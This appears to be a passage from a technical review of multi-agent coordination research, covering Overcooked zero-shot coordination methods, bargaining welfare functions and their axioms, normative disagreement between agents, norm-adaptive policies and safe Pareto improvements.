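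For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ solvable kitchens, and they excluded the five standard layouts from training. All methods trained for 3 billion steps. In cross-play on the standard layouts, the cross-environment agents scored higher on average than agents trained on those layouts, and another 100 million steps on a single layout improved their scores there. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained on one layout with varied partners scored zero. That result mainly shows the limits of training in one kitchen. A fairer comparison of variety in partners and variety in kitchens would also train the agents with varied partners in many kitchens.

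Eighty people then played with the agents in the two hardest standard layouts, 40 in each. The cross-environment agents scored higher than fictitious co-play agents but lower than E3T agents, which had trained on the test layouts. E3T, a 2023 method, trains an agent with a partner that sometimes acts at random and also teaches the agent to predict the partner's next action. People still rated the cross-environment agents more highly as partners and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents give way more readily, which makes them pleasant to work with but can lower the score when the person has a poor plan.

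### Covering many conventions with one extra policy

Training a population also takes more runs when a task has many possible conventions. In Multi-Destination Spread, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different goals, so there are $4! = 24$ ways to assign them. If each self-play run produced one assignment at random, ten runs would cover only about eight assignments, and a developer would need about 90 runs on average to see all 24.

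Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, use the game to test a cheaper source of partners. Their program blocks a few states, so that a partner has to find another way to do the task:

1. The program picks one or more states from earlier games to block.
2. A helper policy, which knows the blocked states, learns by self-play to do the task while keeping away from them.
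3. The agent that the developer will deploy trains on the original task without any penalty. Half of the time its partners are copies of itself, and half of the time they are copies of the helper.

The helper's reward falls as it gets closer to a blocked state $\tilde s$:

$$\tilde R = R - \alpha \sum_{\tilde s} \frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde s \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Blocking a different state gives a different partner, so one helper policy can replace a population of partners.

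Some blocks would make the partner useless, for instance by keeping it away from the plates. The program estimates how much each block would reduce expected reward, $\Delta V(\tilde s)$, and chooses states to block with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde s))$. It raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training, so it chooses all blocks equally often at first and the most damaging ones less often later.

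In Multi-Destination Spread, the agents scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. Fictitious co-play, the next best method, scored 987 and 236. The cross-play scores in four Overcooked layouts, averaged over ten seeds, were:

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
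| Maximum-entropy population | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| Cross-environment cooperation | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Cross-environment cooperation scored below fictitious co-play in three of the four layouts, which casts some doubt on Jha and colleagues' conclusion that varied tasks help more than varied partners. The comparison may be unfair to this method, though, because its agents, by design, never train in the kitchens used for the test.

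In Counter Circuit, the score for state blocking fell from 168 to 119 when the program chose blocked states without regard to the damage this caused. So training with partners that play needlessly badly hurts performance, and not only in small matrix games. Without the helper as a partner, the score fell to 38, the same as E3T's. Kang and colleagues' method also includes the random actions and action prediction used in E3T.

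Forty people played with seven kinds of agent in all five standard layouts, without knowing which kind they were playing with. Agents trained with state blocking had the highest scores in every layout, the fewest collisions per dish delivered and the best ratings for teamwork.

Two choices probably made the lead in the table look larger than it is. Kang and colleagues tuned the penalty size and the maximum number of blocked states separately for each layout, but kept each of the other methods at one setting across all layouts. They also trained every method with an entropy coefficient of 0.01, so they did not test whether plain self-play with a higher coefficient would have closed much of the gap.

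Cross-play between seeds is an imperfect guide to how well agents work with people. In Jha and colleagues' study, which used Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, E3T did better than fictitious co-play when paired with people. But in the table, E3T is far behind fictitious co-play in both layouts, although the two teams' versions of the methods may differ.

### Choosing a response during play

An agent that trains with many partners may settle on a compromise that suits all of them moderately well. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows this in a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number and then learns whether he was right. Every Alice has her own code, so Bob has to work it out as they play. A single best response trained with a few Alices learned to do this fairly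 well, but as the number of Alices grew, it adapted less and fell behind.

In principle, a single best response could not do worse than a set of specialists with a rule for switching between them, because the specialists and the rule together also make up one policy. The trouble is that ordinary training doesn't find it. The paper's remedy is to build the specialists separately:

1. The developer trains a pool of partners by self-play, with random changes to each one's reward so that they develop different habits.
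2. All pairs exchange partners. The similarity of pairs $A$ and $B$ is their cross-play score divided by the average of their self-play scores:

$$\frac{XP(\pi^A, \pi^B)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi^A) + J(\pi^B)\big]}$$

3. A clustering program puts similar pairs into groups, and the developer trains one best response for each group.
4. For each group, a network learns to predict its members' intentions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. Another network learns to do the same from the games of all groups.
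5. During play, the agent compares each group's predictions with those of the general network. It follows the best response for the group whose predictions have been closest so far.

The tests covered seven Overcooked layouts, with ten partners for training and ten others for evaluation. Training several specialists did at least as well as training a single best response in six layouts when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In the Counter Circuit layout, the tests varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners. Both methods improved as the pool grew, but the specialists improved more, so a large pool is more useful to a developer who trains several responses instead of one.

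The partners used for evaluation came from the same procedure as those used for training, with different random changes to the reward, so they probably fell into much the same groups. A partner from another developer might not belong to any of these groups, and the agent would still pick the nearest one. The agent also starts each episode with a random response because it has not yet seen its partner act. It can recover from a bad start over the 400 steps of an Overcooked game, but two vehicles that must swerve immediately have no time to correct a bad first choice.

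## Selecting a target when the principals want different outcomes

Two companies whose agents negotiate a deal care which deal they get, whereas for two vehicles that must swerve immediately, any way of avoiding a crash is equally good. When each agent $i$ has a separate return $J_i(\pi)$, a developer has to decide how to weigh the other side's return against its own.

### Coordination problems and bargaining problems

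A joint policy is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no other joint policy makes one principal better off without making the other worse off. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* defines a coordination problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, in which players who aim for different ones reach none of them. The principals are indifferent between these equilibria in a pure coordination problem and have conflicting preferences over them in a bargaining problem.

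The paper illustrates the difference with versions of a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players choose separately between two concerts, B and S, and get nothing if they choose differently. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are:

| Game | Both choose B | Both choose S |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination problem | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

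A game is symmetric if, whenever the players can get payoffs $(a, b)$, they can also get $(b, a)$. The third game is not symmetric because the players can get $(4, 1)$ but not $(1, 4)$.

Most research on cooperation between learning agents with different interests has used social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other. That temptation is hard to remove, but developers who want their agents to cooperate have one obvious target. In Bach or Stravinsky, neither player gains by choosing differently from the other, so there is no temptation to cheat, but the players may have different ideas of what cooperation means.

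*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "conflict" for any inefficient outcome between parties with partly different interests, so a mismatch at the concerts counts even though neither player means harm. It warns that conflict may get worse as agents become more capable, unlike failures between agents that share a goal.

### What a public coin can settle

In the symmetric game, the players can toss a coin that both see, then both choose B on heads and S on tails. They never mismatch, and each gets 2.5 on average. If they randomise privately, each chooses its favourite concert with probability 0.6 in the game's only symmetric equilibrium. They then match less than half the time and average 1.2 each, which is worse for both than going to either concert together. In a repeated game, they could take turns instead, but they would need to agree which concert comes first.

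*Normative Disagreement* argues that every impartial rule would recommend the coin, where an impartial rule is one that gives the same verdict if the players trade places. This is slightly too strong, because a rule based only on total scores rates all three options at 5 and so does not favor the coin. But nobody has a principled objection to the coin, and both players can see that it treats them alike.

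In the asymmetric game, the same coin gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. The total of 4.5 is less than the 5 they would get from B, and the worse-off player's 1.5 is less than the 2 it would get from S. A principal who cares most about the total has a reason to reject the coin, and so does one who cares most about the worse-off player, so the coin becomes a third option for them to disagree about.

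### Four welfare functions

A welfare function scores joint policies using all the players' returns, so a developer can train toward the joint policy with the highest score. Some of the functions need a disagreement point, $(d_1, d_2)$, which is what the players get if they fail to cooperate. Four are especially common:

$$\begin{aligned} w_{\text{utilitarian}}(\pi) &= J_1(\pi) + J_2(\pi) \\ w_{\text{egalitarian}}(\pi) &= \min\{J_1(\pi) - d_1,\; J_2(\pi) - d_2\} \\ w_{\text{Nash}}(\pi) &= (J_1(\pi) - d_1)(J_2(\pi) - d_2) \\ w_{\text{KS}}(\pi) &= \min\left\{\frac{J_1(\pi) - d_1}{J_1^{\max} - d_1},\; \frac{J_2(\pi) - d_2}{J_2^{\max} - d_2}\right\} \end{aligned}$$

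The first rule maximizes the sum of the players' returns. The second maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains from cooperation, and the third maximizes the product of those gains, considering only policies that leave neither player below its disagreement payoff. The last, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, divides each player's gain by that player's largest possible gain, $J_i^{\max} - d_i$, and maximizes the smaller share. With two players who can use lotteries, it gives both the same share. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which applies this rule to the fair training of predictive models, notes that with more than two players the rule can have several solutions, some of them inefficient.

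In the asymmetric game, a mismatch gives both players 0, so $d_1 = d_2 = 0$. The most that the first player can get is 4, and the most that the second can get is 2. The four scores are:

| Joint policy | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Both choose S | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 | 0.5 |
| Fair public coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** | **0.75** |

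Other lotteries do no better. If the players choose B with probability $p$ and S otherwise, they get $2 + 2p$ and $2 - p$. The Nash product is then

$$(2 + 2p)(2 - p) = 4 + 2p - 2p^2$$

which is highest at $p = 1/2$. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets $(2 + 2p)/4$ equal to $(2 - p)/2$, which also gives $p = 1/2$.

Suppose the first player's developer trains an agent toward the utilitarian optimum and the second player's developer trains one toward the egalitarian optimum. The first agent chooses B, the second chooses S, and both get 0. *Normative Disagreement* uses its title phrase for cases like this, where developers train agents on inconsistent welfare functions. Training toward the compromise doesn't protect a developer either. An agent that follows the coin matches a utilitarian partner only half the time. If the utilitarian agent is the first player, it averages 2 and the other agent averages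 0.5. But agents trained on the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules do well together here, because the two rules happen to pick the same lottery.

Welfare functions can at least rule out some equilibria. If one equilibrium pays 15 and 10 and another pays 1 and 11, an impartial rule has to treat the second as if it paid 11 and 1, which is worse for both players than the first. The paper therefore calls the second equilibrium unreasonable. But if lotteries between the equilibria are allowed, the egalitarian rule would give the second a probability of 1/3, because both players then average 10.33, while the worse-off player would get only 10 if the first were always played.

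### The axioms that separate the rules

All four rules are efficient and impartial. They differ on three further properties, or axioms, and each of these is attractive enough to defend:

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the units of one player's payoffs makes no difference | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an option that the rule doesn't choose makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
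| A player does not lose when its own opportunities improve | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The first axiom matters because a reward function's units are often arbitrary. Multiplying the second player's payoffs by 3 gives the players 4 and 3 under B, and 2 and 6 under S. The utilitarian rule now selects S, because its total is 8 and B's is 7. If the players can't use lotteries, the egalitarian rule switches to B, where the worse-off player gets 3, compared with 2 under S. The two rules have swapped choices although nobody's preferences have changed. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still select a fair coin flip.

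The second axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If we add an outcome with payoffs of 0 and 3 to the original outcomes, the Nash rule still recommends payoffs of 3 and 1.5. But the new outcome raises the second player's highest possible payoff from 2 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to 2.4 and 1.8, where each player gets 60% of its maximum. A principal could object that the new outcome should have no influence, since neither rule selects it.

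Kalai and Smorodinsky reply with the third axiom, individual monotonicity. Suppose the efficient outcomes are (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) and (10, 0), along with lotteries between neighbouring ones. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give each player 7.5. Now suppose that (10, 7) also becomes possible. For every payoff to the first player, the second can get at least as much as before, and sometimes more. Yet the Nash rule now picks (10, 7), so the second player loses 0.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both players about 7.69.

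Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, improving an outcome can make a player worse off, although *Normative Disagreement* says the rule has the broader property that this never happens. In the concert game, if the first player's payoff for B rises from 4 to 6 and nothing else changes, the rule chooses B with probability 4/7, and the second player's average payoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.43. The Nash rule chooses B with probability 3/4, which lowers that average further, to 1.25. This fits the finding in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) that the Nash solution tends to react more strongly when one player has a bargaining advantage.

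The two rules also no longer give the same lottery. Even if both agents read the same random number between 0 and 1, and each chooses B when the number is below its own threshold, they will choose differently about 18% of the time.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes choosing between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules as a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser. Better training can bring each agent closer to its own rule's optimum, but a developer can't use it to decide between the rules.

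The Nash rule can be defended without appealing to fairness, because two selfish players who bargain by making alternating offers approach the Nash solution as they become more patient. When they are less patient, the protocol also affects the result. If two players divide a fixed sum and share a discount factor $\gamma$, the first proposer gets $1/(1+\gamma)$, or about 53% when $\gamma$ is 0.9. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that no amount of training removes this kind of first-mover advantage. The Nash rule therefore predicts what patient bargainers would reach under one particular protocol, so a principal who expects a different protocol has little reason to accept the rule.

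### Making an agreed rule hold

If principals agree on a welfare function, a selfish partner may still be able to gain by departing from it. One general scheme addresses this in four steps:

1. The principals agree on a welfare function $w$ and, if it needs one, a disagreement point.
2. They train cooperative policies that maximise it: $(\pi_1^C, \pi_2^C) = \arg\max_{\pi} w(\pi)$.
3. Each agent gets a test that decides, from what the agent has observed, whether its partner has deviated.
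4. Each agent also gets a punishment policy, to which it switches if the test detects a deviation.

*Normative Disagreement* defines a norm in much the same way, as a set of acceptable policies together with rules for detecting deviations and policies for punishing them.

The simplest test compares the partner's actions with those of its cooperative policy. If the agent can't see those actions, it can check its own rewards and switch when

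$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} r_1^k < \bar{r}_1^{\,C} - \kappa_t$$

where $\bar{r}_1^{\,C}$ is the average reward it expects under cooperation and $\kappa_t$ is an allowance for bad luck. A developer can also train a network to estimate the probability that the partner is cooperating.

The harshest punishment for departing from the agreed policy is to hold the partner's return as low as possible for the rest of the game. Neither agent gains by deviating under this threat if both can observe deviations with certainty and care enough about the future. If observation is imperfect, however, a single false alarm ends cooperation permanently. Under a milder policy, an agent punishes its partner only long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, then returns to cooperation.

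The scheme depends on the first step. If the principals train their agents on different welfare functions, each agent may treat the other's sincere attempt to cooperate as a deviation. In the repeated concert game, the first player can punish the second by always choosing B, which limits the second to 1 per round. The second can punish the first by always choosing S, which limits the first to 2 per round. If both punish at once, they choose different concerts forever and get nothing. *Normative Disagreement* proves more generally that, in a class of repeated games, some pairs of policies that are optimal for different welfare functions eventually push each player's return down to, or below, the level that the other player could force on it.

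Even if the agents avoided punishing each other, they would still lose by following different rules. Suppose the utilitarian and egalitarian joint policies are both equilibria. If the second player follows the egalitarian policy, the first player's best response earns 2 per round, so its utilitarian policy earns at most 2. If the first player follows the utilitarian policy, the second earns at most 1. If both followed the same rule, whichever it was, one player would earn more than these limits and the other would earn no less. The paper states this result for any pairing of the two rules, but the argument works only when each agent follows the rule that favours its own principal.

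### Experiments with fixed welfare functions

*Normative Disagreement* tests two training methods in two social dilemmas and two asymmetric bargaining problems. The social dilemmas are the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player pick up red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players therefore do best jointly when each takes only coins of its own colour.

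The first bargaining problem is the asymmetric concert game, played repeatedly. The second is a new version of the Coin Game with two coins on the grid at a time. Both players must step on the Cooperation coin together to collect it, and one benefits more. Only the player of the matching colour can take the Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total reward. Under a rule that also gives weight to equality, the player who benefits less can occasionally take a Disagreement coin.

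Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the first training method, follows the scheme above. It trains a cooperative policy on a welfare function that the developer chooses. During play, it compares the rewards from the partner's actual action with those from the action that the cooperative policy would have taken. If the partner has gained too much by deviating, the agent punishes it for a limited time. The experimenters used the utilitarian function and an inequity-averse one,

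$$w_{\text{IA}}(\pi) = J_1(\pi) + J_2(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[|e_1 - e_2|\big]$$

where $e_i$ is a running total of player $i$'s recent rewards and $\beta$ sets the penalty for inequality. In the concert game, this second function leads to S, as the egalitarian rule does. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, explain that they chose these two functions mainly because ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise them. The experiments therefore don't test agents trained directly on the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rules.

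The second method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. A LOLA learner follows the gradient of its own return, like an ordinary policy-gradient learner, but it also considers how changing its parameters $\theta_1$ will affect its partner's next learning step:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} J_1\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} J_2$$

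Here $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The last term rewards the learner for steering its partner toward behaviour that benefits the learner. In social dilemmas, this tends to produce cooperation backed by the threat of retaliation.

The draft gives the average payoffs per round for tit-for-tat agents in the concert game, over 40 training runs:

| Agents | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
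| Both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One utilitarian, one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In this game, agents from different runs lost very little when they shared a welfare function. Agents with different functions kept going to different concerts and got nothing, regardless of which player had which function. They didn't punish each other, because the tit-for-tat test checks whether a partner profits from deviating, and neither player profits from a mismatch.

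LOLA agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with the partners they had trained with, but only 1.30 and 0.70 with partners from other runs. Agents from some runs had learned to always choose B, others to always choose S, and others to alternate. Training left the choice between the welfare functions to chance, much as self-play leaves the choice of lever to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, LOLA agents from different runs all cooperated.

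Payoffs in different games aren't directly comparable, so *Normative Disagreement* also uses a normalised score. If $W$ is the set of welfare functions in the experiment and $\pi^d$ is a joint policy in which cooperation fails, the score is

$$\max_{w \in W}\; \frac{w(\pi) - w(\pi^d)}{\max_{\pi'} w(\pi') - w(\pi^d)}$$

A pair scores 1 if it does as well as possible according to at least one of the functions, and 0 if it does no better than $\pi^d$ according to any of them. In the concert game, always choosing B and always choosing S both score 1. The measure is deliberately lenient, so a low score means the pair does poorly according to every function.

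In the two social dilemmas, the agents generally still cooperated in cross-play. In the two bargaining problems, cross-play scores were slightly lower than self-play scores when both agents followed the same welfare function and much lower when they followed different ones. For tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game, cross-play scores averaged 0.82 between utilitarian agents and 0.95 between inequity-averse agents. When one agent was utilitarian and the other inequity-averse, they scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent followed which function.

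This difference probably comes from each agent's role, though the paper doesn't explain it. If the player who benefits less from the Cooperation coin is inequity-averse, it takes Disagreement coins as compensation, and a utilitarian partner may punish it for this. The experimenters saw tit-for-tat agents treat such moves as defection. If the roles are reversed, the inequity-averse player is willing to give compensation that its utilitarian partner never takes, so no conflict arises. Different welfare functions may therefore cause little trouble when each agent's function favours the other player.

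Utilitarian training in the concert game sometimes produced the egalitarian outcome, and the experimenters also discarded those runs. A real developer could do the same after checking the agent in self-play. But the discarded runs show that specifying a welfare function doesn't guarantee that training will maximise it. In the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian policies. The experimenters labelled the policies slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", so the comparison between different welfare functions in that game is weak and showed little extra failure.

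*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test scenarios for multi-agent learning, includes a related test in which players gather resources that stand for Bach or Stravinsky. Their partners are trained either to always choose the same one, whatever their own preference, or to switch between the two every second time. Since these partners never give way, the scenarios test how well an agent adapts, but not what happens when two agents both insist on their own target.

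Newer learning methods could make a repeat of the 2021 experiments more informative. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) simplifies the idea behind LOLA by making mutually beneficial actions more likely when the agents' past interaction has been good for both. It reports better cooperation than earlier methods in a range of social dilemmas. But in a bargaining problem, B and S are both mutually beneficial, so a learner that seeks only mutual benefit could still settle on either.

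### What the rules take for granted

The welfare functions use both players' payoffs, but a developer may know only its own. The 2021 experiments gave the agents full knowledge of each other's rewards. Tit-for-tat needs this knowledge during training and deployment, and the exact version of LOLA needs it during training. *Normative Disagreement* acknowledges that real principals may have different simulators and may not report their preferences honestly. Principals have a reason to lie, because under the utilitarian rule the second player could get its preferred concert by tripling the payoffs it reports.

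The utilitarian and egalitarian rules also require payoffs in comparable units, which is reasonable in some tasks. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026), for example, two travelling agents help each other along their routes, and each agent's payoff is the time it saves. The paper compares all four rules for choosing between the agents' efficient joint plans, but it assumes a mechanism that keeps both agents on the same plan, so a disagreement about the rule can't cause a mismatch.

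Companies that value a contract differently may have no common unit for comparing their payoffs. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules avoid this problem if the payoff scales differ only in their units and zero points, but not if they differ in shape. Suppose two parties divide 1 unit of profit. If each party's payoff is its share, both rules split the profit evenly. If the second party's agent instead reports the square root of its share as its payoff, the first party gets 2/3 under the Nash rule and about 0.62 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) warns that learned models of people's preferences may distort payoffs in this way. It proposes that a mediator ask each agent only for the direction in which it would most like to change the current proposal. This method doesn't need payoffs, but the parties must accept a common mediator and be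 able to adjust the decision gradually.

All the rules except the utilitarian one also depend on the disagreement point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes it as each agent's fallback return, which designers have to specify but usually leave implicit. Suppose the first player in the concert game could get 1 elsewhere if cooperation failed. The Nash product becomes $(1 + 2p)(2 - p)$, which is highest at $p = 3/4$, so the first player's average rises from 3 to 3.5. Each principal therefore has a reason to exaggerate its fallback. If one developer assumes a fallback of 0 for the first player and the other assumes 1, their agents choose different concerts a quarter of the time, even with the same welfare function and public random number.

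*Normative Disagreement* assumes fairly reasonable principals. It argues that developers will not insist on an equilibrium that no impartial rule supports, because they know that doing so risks a breakdown. That may rule out the most one-sided demands, but a self-interested principal can still choose the impartial rule that suits it best. In the concert game, the first player's principal gets 4 under the utilitarian rule and 2 under the egalitarian rule, while the second player's principal gets 1 under the utilitarian rule and 2 under the egalitarian rule. Each can defend its preferred rule as fair, and the other cannot tell whether the argument is sincere.

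Even sincere principals may not agree on one rule. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* cites an experiment in which people preferred something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than to the Nash solution, but Stastny and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive about which welfare function people prefer.

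## Adapting to a partner's norm and agreeing in advance

If principals cannot agree on one welfare function beforehand, their agents may still avoid a breakdown by changing rules during play. In the repeated concert game, an agent that always chooses B and a partner that always chooses S get nothing, however long they play. If either recognised the other's rule and adopted it, both would gain.

### Norm-adaptive policies

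*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* describes this ability in terms of norms. A norm combines normative (acceptable) policies with rules for detecting deviations and policies for punishing them. An agent complies with a norm if it follows a normative policy as long as its rule detects no deviation, and a punishment policy when it detects one. One norm for the concert game is that both players always choose B and keep choosing B after any deviation. This already punishes a player who deviates, because that player gets nothing in that round. Always choosing S is a second norm of the same kind.

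A norm-adaptive policy has a set of two or more norms and a function that selects which one the agent follows after each history. The function must select every norm in the set after at least one possible history. The rule for switching between norms can belong to a higher-order norm, so principals may also disagree about how their agents should resolve disagreements.

### Switching before punishing

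The paper tests the idea with a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat that has a set $\mathcal{W}$ of welfare functions instead of a single function $w$. This version, amTFT($\mathcal{W}$), works as follows:

1. The agent starts with one function from $\mathcal{W}$, which it picks at random or by an order of preference.
2. It checks whether its partner is merely following a different welfare function. If so, it draws a function from $\mathcal{W}$ again and plays by that one.
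3. If it detects real defection instead, it punishes the partner, as the original algorithm does.

The version with one function ignored mismatches in the concert game and punished good-faith moves in the asymmetric Coin Game. Checking whether the partner is using a different function before looking for defection addresses both faults, if the agent can tell a different function from defection. A selfish partner has a reason to imitate whichever acceptable rule suits it best.

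A simple case shows how quickly two flexible agents can agree. Suppose they have the same two welfare functions, recognise a mismatch after one round, and then each draw again with equal probability. They match with probability 1/2 in every further round, so the average number of further rounds up to the first match is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2$$

The agents lose two rounds on average, the original mismatch and one more, which is a tenth of a 20-round game. The random draw matters because if both agents switched to the other function after each mismatch, they would keep swapping functions and never match.

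Agreement takes longer when the sets are larger or overlap less. If one agent has $m$ functions, the other has $n$, and they share $k$, a draw matches with probability $k/(mn)$, assuming that different functions select different outcomes, so the average wait is $mn/k$ rounds. Two agents with three functions each and only one in common would need nine rounds on average, and agents with none in common would never agree. An agent can shorten the wait by giving more weight to the functions its partner is likely to use.

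All of this takes time, so it does not help agents that meet only once and choose immediately.

### Measured gains

In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. The paper also gives normalised scores for the asymmetric Coin Game, where 1 is the best possible score under at least one of the two welfare functions. The rows show one player's set and the columns the other's:

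| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the pairing that scored 0.12, making only the inequity-averse agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making only the utilitarian agent flexible raised it to 0.91. Making both flexible also raised it to 0.91.

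When the agents had the opposite functions, they already scored 0.92, so there was little room for improvement. Making the inequity-averse agent flexible lowered that score to 0.85, although the table gives no error estimates and the difference may be due to chance. The experimenters also made the test easier by supplying both functions. An agent can't switch to its partner's rule if that rule is outside its set. Switching welfare functions also can't resolve a disagreement about facts, such as whether a threat is a bluff.

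### The price of flexibility

When a flexible agent meets an inflexible one, the inflexible agent gets the outcome it prefers. An appendix to *Normative Disagreement* argues that developers cannot fully avoid this. When agents follow equilibria of different welfare functions, what each can earn is limited. In the concert game, the limits are 2 per round for the first player and 1 for the second. If the second player gives way to B, the first can earn 4. But then choosing S together is no longer an equilibrium, because the first player can do better by insisting on B. Giving way therefore makes the second player more robust but also exploitable, and better communication does not remove this trade-off.

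The developers' choice between a fixed and a flexible agent is therefore a game of its own. Suppose a fixed agent insists on its principal's favourite concert, and two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either. Ignoring the few rounds before they agree, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Second agent fixed on S | Second agent flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First agent fixed on B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
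| First agent flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

According to the paper, replacing a fixed agent with a flexible one whose set includes the fixed agent's function leaves neither player worse off. In this table, the result depends on the partner. Both players gain when the partner is fixed, but the first player's average falls from 4 to 3 when the partner is flexible.

If the first developer thinks that its partner is fixed with probability $q$, a flexible agent is the better choice when

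$$2q + 3(1-q) > 4(1-q) \iff q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The second developer's threshold is also 1/3. If exactly a third of agents on each side were fixed, neither developer would have a reason to change, and 1/9 of pairs would get nothing. Flexibility becomes more attractive as the payoff from a mismatch falls. If a mismatch gave the first player −7 instead of 0, its developer should choose a flexible agent whenever $q$ is above 1/10.

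A developer can also limit what a partner gains by insisting. Suppose the second agent joins an inflexible partner at B in slightly less than three quarters of the rounds. The partner then averages slightly less than the 3 it would get from a fair public coin, so it gains nothing by insisting. This deters the partner's developer only if they know about it in advance. If the partner insists anyway, the second agent gets about 0.75 per round instead of the 1 it would get by always joining.

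### Safe Pareto improvements

Principals can also leave their disagreement unresolved and make a breakdown less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider principals who trust their representatives to play a game but cannot predict which outcome the representatives will reach. Let $\Pi(\Gamma)$ be the outcome of game $\Gamma$. New instructions that turn $\Gamma$ into $\Gamma^s$ are a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if

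$$u_i(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \ge u_i(\Pi(\Gamma)) \quad \text{for every principal } i, \text{ with certainty}$$

where $u_i$ is the principal's own payoff, even if the instructions give the representative different payoffs. The principals do not need to assign probabilities to the outcomes, because nobody does worse in any of them.

In their example, two countries claim a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or yield, with or without raising an army. A country with an army gets 5 against a country without one, which gets −5, so both representatives raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a war. The parliaments can prevent the war by changing the instructions:

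1. Neither representative may raise an army.
2. If both demand the desert without armies, each representative must treat the result as being as bad as war, with a payoff of −3.
3. Each instruction applies only if the other country has given the same one.

The countries' real payoffs are then:

| Representatives' choices | Default, with armies | New instructions, without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
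| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so we can expect them to make the same choices. Both countries gain 4 when the representatives would have gone to war, and otherwise nothing changes. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, for instance, each representative demands the desert with probability 1/4. War would happen 1/16 of the time, and preventing it raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

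The pretended loss of 3 is essential to the agreement. If the unarmed representatives acted on the real payoffs, they would always do better by demanding the desert, so both countries would get 1. A country that would have received the desert unopposed without the agreement would then get 1 instead of 2.

The result depends on several assumptions. The principals must be able to see each other's instructions and bind their representatives to them. The representatives must ignore any option that is always worse than another, and removing such options must not change how they play. They must also play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and payoff scales.

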